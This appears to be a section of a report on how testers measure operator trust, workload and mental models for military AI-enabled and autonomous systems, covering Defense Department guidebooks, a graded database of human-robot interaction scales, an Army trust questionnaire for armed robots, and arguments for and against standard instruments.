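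Information quality is whether a system gives people accurate, complete and timely information for the decision they have to make. Testers can check accuracy and speed against a record, but completeness depends on the decision. The program might mark a truck correctly within two seconds without showing that the image is six hours old. That would not matter to someone counting trucks for a monthly report, but it would matter to someone choosing a target. A general scale can hardly cover such details, so testers have to ask users what they needed and did not get.

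### Two guidebooks in 2025

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers testing done while engineers are still building a system, before the final realistic trials. It includes a table of recommended actions for the human concepts and lists calibrated trust among the areas that teams should test early to avoid costly rework. The department calls it a first release and plans to add more on generative AI.

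A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September. It covers military systems that act physically, such as robotic vehicles, but not software that only advises people, so it excludes the program that marks vehicles. In it, the department acknowledges that its models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

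The reasons it gives apply to most of the instruments in the earlier sections. Questionnaires about users' opinions are not enough, and reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what people contribute in a complex mission. Existing metrics depend on single-use test cases that do not treat the person and the machine as partners. Programmes often have little money for measuring human performance. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) similarly argues that testers have concentrated on whether the machine performs well and neglected how it fits with its operators.

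Designing a system to include a human operator may add little protection, and testing the machine alone would not reveal this. The Department of Defense gives the example of missile defence, where the time to respond may be so short that the operator cannot exercise judgement and either trusts the system blindly or refuses to use it.

The department distinguishes three levels of human involvement. A person may have to approve each action, may monitor the system and step in when necessary, or may have no part in its decisions. A system can move between these levels during a mission, and testers also have to test the transitions. This complicates any standard measure of reliance. Researchers can count approvals when the operator has to give them, but if she only monitors the system and never steps in, the reason could be justified trust, misplaced trust or inattention.

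### Agreeing on words before instruments

The department has made more progress in standardising its definitions. Pomales (2025) explains in *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* that people often confuse trust with trustworthiness, and that the department now follows definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The definition of trust is almost the same as Lee and See's.

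The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also separates trust from trustworthiness. It describes a trustworthy system as one that above all performs well, but is also safe, secure, understandable and controllable, and reports problems it cannot handle. Testers should find out in which conditions the system works, in which it fails, and where its performance remains uncertain.

Those results would also let them measure calibration. Suppose testers find that a robotic vehicle drives itself dependably in six conditions and undependably in four. They ask an operator when she would let it drive itself, and she names five of the dependable conditions and three of the undependable ones. She overtrusts the vehicle in three conditions and undertrusts it in one, so her instructors know which four to work on.

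Testers can do this only for a small sample of conditions. The department estimates that weather, terrain, other traffic and enemy action could combine into billions or trillions of situations. The choice of conditions therefore affects the result at least as much as the choice of questionnaire, and a standard questionnaire does not help testers choose conditions.

### A database that grades scales

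The Defense Department also has an official repository of validated scales, which saves testers from writing their own questions. But a scale can be called "validated" after one small study or several large ones. George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales gives more detail because reviewers grade the evidence. Saad, Roesler and colleagues (2026), whose affiliations include the US Naval Research Laboratory, explain in *The human-robot interaction scale database* that objective measures such as task time cannot capture people's perceptions and emotions, so researchers also need sound questionnaires.

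Reviewers check the paper that introduced a scale against 13 steps in good questionnaire design. The steps include reporting the full initial set of questions, explaining why some were removed, and testing consistency and validity. The HRI Scale Database converts the number of steps into a percentage:

| Scale | What it measures | Steps met, out of 13 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration | Trust | 11 | 85 |
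| Trust in Automation (Körber) | Trust | 8 | 62 |
| Jian scale | Trust | 6 | 46 |
| Subjective Workload Assessment Technique | Workload | 6 | 46 |
| NASA-TLX | Workload | 5 | 38 |
| Robot Threat Assessment | Mental models | 5 | 38 |
| System Usability Scale | Ease of use | 3 | 23 |
| Mental Models of Robots | Mental models | 2 | 15 |

The two mental-model scales have low grades, and Mental Models of Robots has the lowest in the database. This fits CDAO's conclusion that testers have no suitable scale for mental models. The highest-graded trust scale has items on things such as the dependability of a robot's gripper and how fast it picks things up, so it would be useful in a factory but not for a drone or a chatbot. The database has no situation awareness scales, and it omits TOAST, the trust questionnaire written for defence systems.

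A grade describes how thoroughly a paper documents a scale's development. The HRI Scale Database's *Why didn't my scale get a 100% rating?* explains that a low grade means the paper did not include or report some analyses, not that researchers should avoid the scale. The reviewers grade each paper separately, so the recent validation studies of the Jian scale do not raise its grade of 46. A newer version of a scale can also have a lower grade than the original, as with the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, whose first version scores 62 and second version scores 23.

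A high grade doesn't guarantee that a scale will work the same way with new people either. The Self-Efficacy in HRI Scale, which measures how confident people are in their ability to deal with robots, has a grade of 85. According to the review *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, the scale's developers first found two factors, but that structure fitted badly when they tested the German version on other people. After they removed some questions, a single factor fitted well in German and later in English. If a government had made the scale compulsory after the first study, it would have standardised a version that later had to be revised.

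### A questionnaire written for soldiers

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways of showing that AI systems deserve their users' trust. As part of that work, a US Army laboratory in New Jersey wrote a questionnaire about armed robots and drones. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that existing trust questionnaires are too general for this purpose. Researchers had validated them mainly with civilians or with young service members who had little experience of soldiers' work, and none of these participants had to worry about a weapon killing someone on their own side.

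The team collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with robots the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
| Demonstrations | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live fire |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Mock battles | 18 | Operated new systems against an opposing force over three weeks |
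| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or fired a robot's gun |

The events became more realistic over time, and mistakes in the early ones informed the design of the virtual environment. But "trust" does not mean quite the same thing across all six events. Soldiers at the tabletop exercise rated machines they could only imagine, so their answers reflect expectations, whereas soldiers at the live-fire event rated machines they had just used and seen work or fail.

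Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote the questions with advice from specialists at the US Military Academy at West Point, including a major and a sergeant with wide experience. Many questions are about whether soldiers would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" (a fellow soldier) for jobs such as giving covering fire, staying hidden, avoiding fire on friendly troops and carrying out an order to kill. Soldiers answered on scales from 1 to 5, marked statements true or false, and wrote short explanations.

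This comparison is closer to the choice that a squad leader has to make, but the answer depends on the buddy as well as the robot. Two soldiers could trust the robot equally to give adequate covering fire and still answer differently, because one serves with an excellent machine gunner and prefers the buddy, while the other serves with a poor one and prefers the robot. The questionnaire therefore measures something closer to intended reliance than to trust.

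### Four factors, one of them unexplained

Mezzacappa and colleagues used factor analysis to find out what the questions measured, with data from 67 soldiers across the mock battles, the engineering event and the virtual environment. The analysis produced four factors. One covered whether the machine works and follows the mission plan, another whether it is negligent or dangerous, and another how it compares with a soldier. The team could not make sense of the fourth, because its questions were positive statements about trust but had negative loadings. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust".

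Finding several factors is not in itself a failure. The first two resemble the trust and distrust factors that other researchers have found in the Jian scale, and the comparison factor probably reflects the many questions about battle buddies. The negative loadings alone are not a problem either, because reversing the sign of every loading on a factor leaves the model's fit unchanged. A factor on which every trust question loads negatively therefore measures trust in reverse. The separation of those questions from the other positive ones still needs an explanation.

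The team suspects that a few questions are confusing or double-barrelled, meaning that they ask two things at once. A hypothetical example is "The robot follows orders and keeps me hidden". A soldier whose robot is obedient but noisy has no good answer. Some soldiers will respond to the first half and others to the second, so the question will relate to several factors without measuring any of them well.

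The sample could also explain an odd factor. Sixty-seven people is a small sample for a factor analysis, and the three events used different machines. If a drone at one event was noisy and hard to launch, while a robot at another was quiet and easy to start, answers about noise and starting would rise and fall together even though the two are unrelated. The analysis might then produce a factor that describes the equipment. Mixing true-or-false questions with five-point scales could also produce an odd factor, since answers in the same format can group together regardless of topic.

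A larger group of soldiers rating the same machine would help to separate these explanations. The laboratory also planned to give soldiers established questionnaires, which would show whether the new questions add anything beyond them, such as helping to predict which soldiers relied on the machine in the virtual environment. Mezzacappa and colleagues recorded reliance there but have not yet reported such a comparison.

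The live-fire event had the most promising design. Three groups of soldiers used drones that succeeded to different degrees, so the team could check whether trust followed performance. But all three drones broke and the exercise ended early. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. After these failures, high trust scores on a questionnaire would have been more worrying than low ones.

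Researchers also spent a month with soldiers, recording them with body cameras and microphones as they planned the mock battles, fought them and discussed the results. These recordings may show what soldiers mean by trust before anyone writes more questions about it, but they are slow to analyse, and the team was still processing them when it published its paper.

### The case for one set of instruments

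Results are easier to compare when testers use the same instruments. Suppose one programme reports an average of 4.8 for its robot on the Jian scale and another reports 5.4 for a rival robot on TOAST. A buyer cannot tell whether soldiers trust one robot more than the other, because the two scales have different questions and typical scores. This problem is common in user-experience research, where 60 studies presented at the CHI conference from 2019 to 2022 used 85 different scales, about 71% of them only once.

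Common instruments would also make small tests more useful. Military trials rarely have many participants, because soldiers' time is expensive and prototypes are scarce. If trust ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average from 25 soldiers has a margin of error of about half a point. Pooling ten comparable tests of that size would reduce it to about 0.15. Only tests of the same system could be pooled to estimate trust in it, but tests of many systems could help researchers establish typical scores. The two reviews of typical NASA-TLX scores were possible only because so many people had used the same six ratings.

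Standard instruments would help testers who are not specialists, because good questions are hard to write. The Army laboratory specialises in studying soldiers' behaviour and consulted experienced officers, but it still wrote confusing questions. An engineer with a week to prepare a test would probably do worse. Software could also keep the wording, response scale and scoring the same from test to test, which would prevent the alterations that the review of the Jian scale warned about.

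Test pilots already use standard scales. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes one for workload and a six-level one for oscillations that occur when a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. On the workload scale, pilots answer a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to a numbered description. A pilot's rating therefore corresponds to a particular description, whereas respondents decide for themselves what a 5 on the Jian scale means.

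These scales work partly because they have a narrow purpose. Pilots rate the effort of a specified flight task they have just flown. If an AI system flew the task, a low workload rating might only mean that the pilot had stopped paying attention. Neither scale measures whether the pilot could predict the AI's actions or would have noticed a mistake. Test pilots would need additional scales for that. The existing scales would be useful models for designing them but would not supply the questions.

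### The case against

Trust depends on the task and the stakes, but the Jian scale's statements specify neither. A soldier may agree that a robot is "dependable" when it carries water and disagree when the same robot carries a gun. A statement about firing near friendly troops would be clearer but wouldn't suit a supply robot.

Identical questions do not guarantee comparable answers. An infantry squad and a helicopter crew may both average 5.2, but the score can mean different things if one group gives high marks readily and the other reserves them for equipment that has never failed. Researchers can test for this by checking whether each question has the same factor loading and typical answer in both groups, but they need large samples. Standard questionnaires are therefore more useful for comparing versions of one system with similar operators than for ranking different systems across the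 armed forces.

A standard can also keep a weak instrument in use. The System Usability Scale was the most popular scale in the CHI studies mentioned above, although the paper that introduced it met only three of the 13 steps. A popular scale becomes harder to replace as results accumulate, because researchers want data they can compare with earlier studies. A government standard would make it harder still, and contracts might then require the instrument long after researchers had found a better one.

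The Department of Defense is wary of writing particular metrics into policy. Changing technology can make them obsolete, and they are subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a contract required soldiers to give a robot an average trust rating of at least 5 out of 7. The manufacturer could meet the target by improving the robot, but also by arranging an easy route for the trial or giving soldiers an optimistic briefing. Trust is an especially bad target because more trust is not always better. If the robot is undependable in mud, soldiers who have seen it only on dry ground will rate it highly enough to satisfy the contract, and they will be in danger if they rely on it in mud.

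Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that testers should involve users throughout a system's life and adapt traditional human-factors methods to systems that need continued monitoring after deployment. A standard designed for one trial before purchase would miss changes in trust after a software update alters the machine's behaviour.

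### Standards and civilian toolkits

Formal standards mostly do not specify which instrument to use. The international standard ISO 10075-3 sets requirements for methods of measuring mental workload but leaves users to choose the method. A US standard, HFES 400-2021, defines nine Human Readiness Levels, which describe how ready a technology is for people to use safely and effectively. The Department of Defense worked with the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society to adopt the standard.

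The levels complement the technology readiness levels that engineers use to describe how mature a machine is, and part of the draft standard covers the relationship between the two (HFES, 2021). A drone could have a high technology level and a low human readiness level if its flight software had been proven in hundreds of flights but nobody had checked whether a tired soldier could land it in the dark. Managers can use the scale to see how far a programme has come in designing for people and testing with them. The scale does not include a trust questionnaire, and a programme could reach a high level with poorly chosen measures of trust.

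Civilian collections tend to serve one industry or one kind of study. The University of Twente's *Tools for Society* page offers a Human Factor Toolkit for Railways, for simulation studies that include a human operator. It also offers a free scale that measures people's experience of working with industrial robots. The university describes the scale as pre-validated and open for testing, and asks researchers to cite it even if they use only part of it, which would at least help others find altered versions.

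### A common core with local additions

Testers could combine a small set of common measures with questions written for each system. The Army laboratory's plan to give soldiers both established questionnaires and new ones is a version of this. A common core might look like this:

| | Same in every test | Written for each system |
|---|---|---|
| System performance | A record of the system's output, the operator's decision and the correct answer | The conditions to test |
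| Trust | One published questionnaire with unaltered wording, reporting trust and distrust separately | Questions about the particular task and its risks |
| Workload | The six TLX ratings on one response scale | The period of work to rate |
| Awareness | Rules for stopping the task and scoring the answers | The questions themselves |

This design answers much of the objection about task and stakes, because armed robots and supply robots could have different local questions. A standard also does not have to fix the questions, as the awareness row shows. No list of SAGAT questions could suit both a submarine and a drone, but testers of both can use the same method to write the questions, decide when to ask them and calculate the scores.

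The compromise works only if testers keep the core questions separate from the local ones. They should report the core score on its own, since adding three local questions to it would create another altered scale. They should also ask the core questions first, because answering five questions about friendly fire may lead a soldier to rate the robot's general dependability lower. Before relying on a local question, they should at least ask a few operators to explain what they think it means. That would catch most double-barrelled questions before a trial.

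Local questions make the questionnaire longer. If the core took four minutes and the local questions three, answering both after each of six missions would take 42 minutes of a soldier's day. Tired people give careless answers, so testers might ask the core questions after every mission and the local ones only at the end. If the local questions are about events that soldiers quickly forget, testers might instead ask those after every mission and the core questions at the end.

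A common core could still keep a weak questionnaire in use. The institution responsible for the core could set a date for reviewing each instrument. Before replacing one, it could have operators answer both the old and new versions. If the two sets of scores were closely related, researchers could estimate which new score corresponds to an old 5 and keep using earlier results. If they were only weakly related, as the Jian and Chancey scales were, no conversion would work, and testers would have to choose between a better measure and results they can compare with earlier ones.

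The record of system performance is the easiest part of the core to justify, because it does not depend on any theory of trust and would remain useful even if testers replaced every questionnaire.
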